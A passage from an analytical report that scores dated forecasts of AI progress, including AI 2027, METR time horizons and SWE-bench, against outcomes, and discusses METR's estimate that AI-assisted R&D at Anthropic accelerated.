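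Both can be true if agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, and the table gives some support for this. The odds of success were 50% lower for the longer group of tasks than for the shorter group in March, and 37% lower in October. This evidence is weak because there are only two groups and the researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

### Forecasts against outcomes

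The table compares dated forecasts with what happened. The first three come from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the leaders of the AI Futures Project. Ryan Greenblatt is an AI safety researcher.

| Forecast | Basis | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench, the software-repair test, by the end of August 2025 | Trend and judgement | About 75% | Too fast |
| An 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025 | Accelerating trend | About 4 hours in early 2026 | Too fast by a few months |
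| Tasks of several months by late 2026 | Accelerating trend | No reliable measurement; about 16 minutes on OpenAI's own tasks at 80% success | Probably much too fast |
| A speed-up from AI of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 (Greenblatt) | Judgement | About double the earlier pace at Anthropic, probably mostly because of AI | Too slow, if the attribution is right |
| A pass rate that levels off at 0.645 (Khatri and colleagues) | First half of the same training run | About 0.65 | Very small |

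The forecast in the first row clearly missed. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out, so the forecast required a gain of 21 points, but the actual gain was 11. For the second row, tdo's thread shows how easily people can dismiss a forecast too early. After GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes in August 2025, one commenter could not see how any model would reach eight times that within the year. METR's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours early in 2026.

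Naam says *AI 2027* overestimates the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100. That is a fair warning to anyone who reads the scenario as a description of ordinary work, but *AI 2027* makes its forecast on METR's scale and expects real work to be harder.

Other forecasters expected too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts about AI, wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. It is too early to score the panel's longer-range forecasts. In a June 2026 survey, its median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming such a system arrives this century.

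In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports the estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

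The acceleration is more certain than its cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders also cannot fully examine the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Even so, the AI Futures Project and others moved their forecasts earlier in response, as Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

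Only the last forecast in the table used training dynamics, and it was the most accurate. It was also the easiest to make, since Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a run with a fixed recipe. The other forecasts depended on how much developers would spend, what methods they would invent and when they would release the results, and a training curve doesn't contain any of that information.

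Trend forecasts also depend on which models the forecaster can access. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR included Anthropic's unreleased models.
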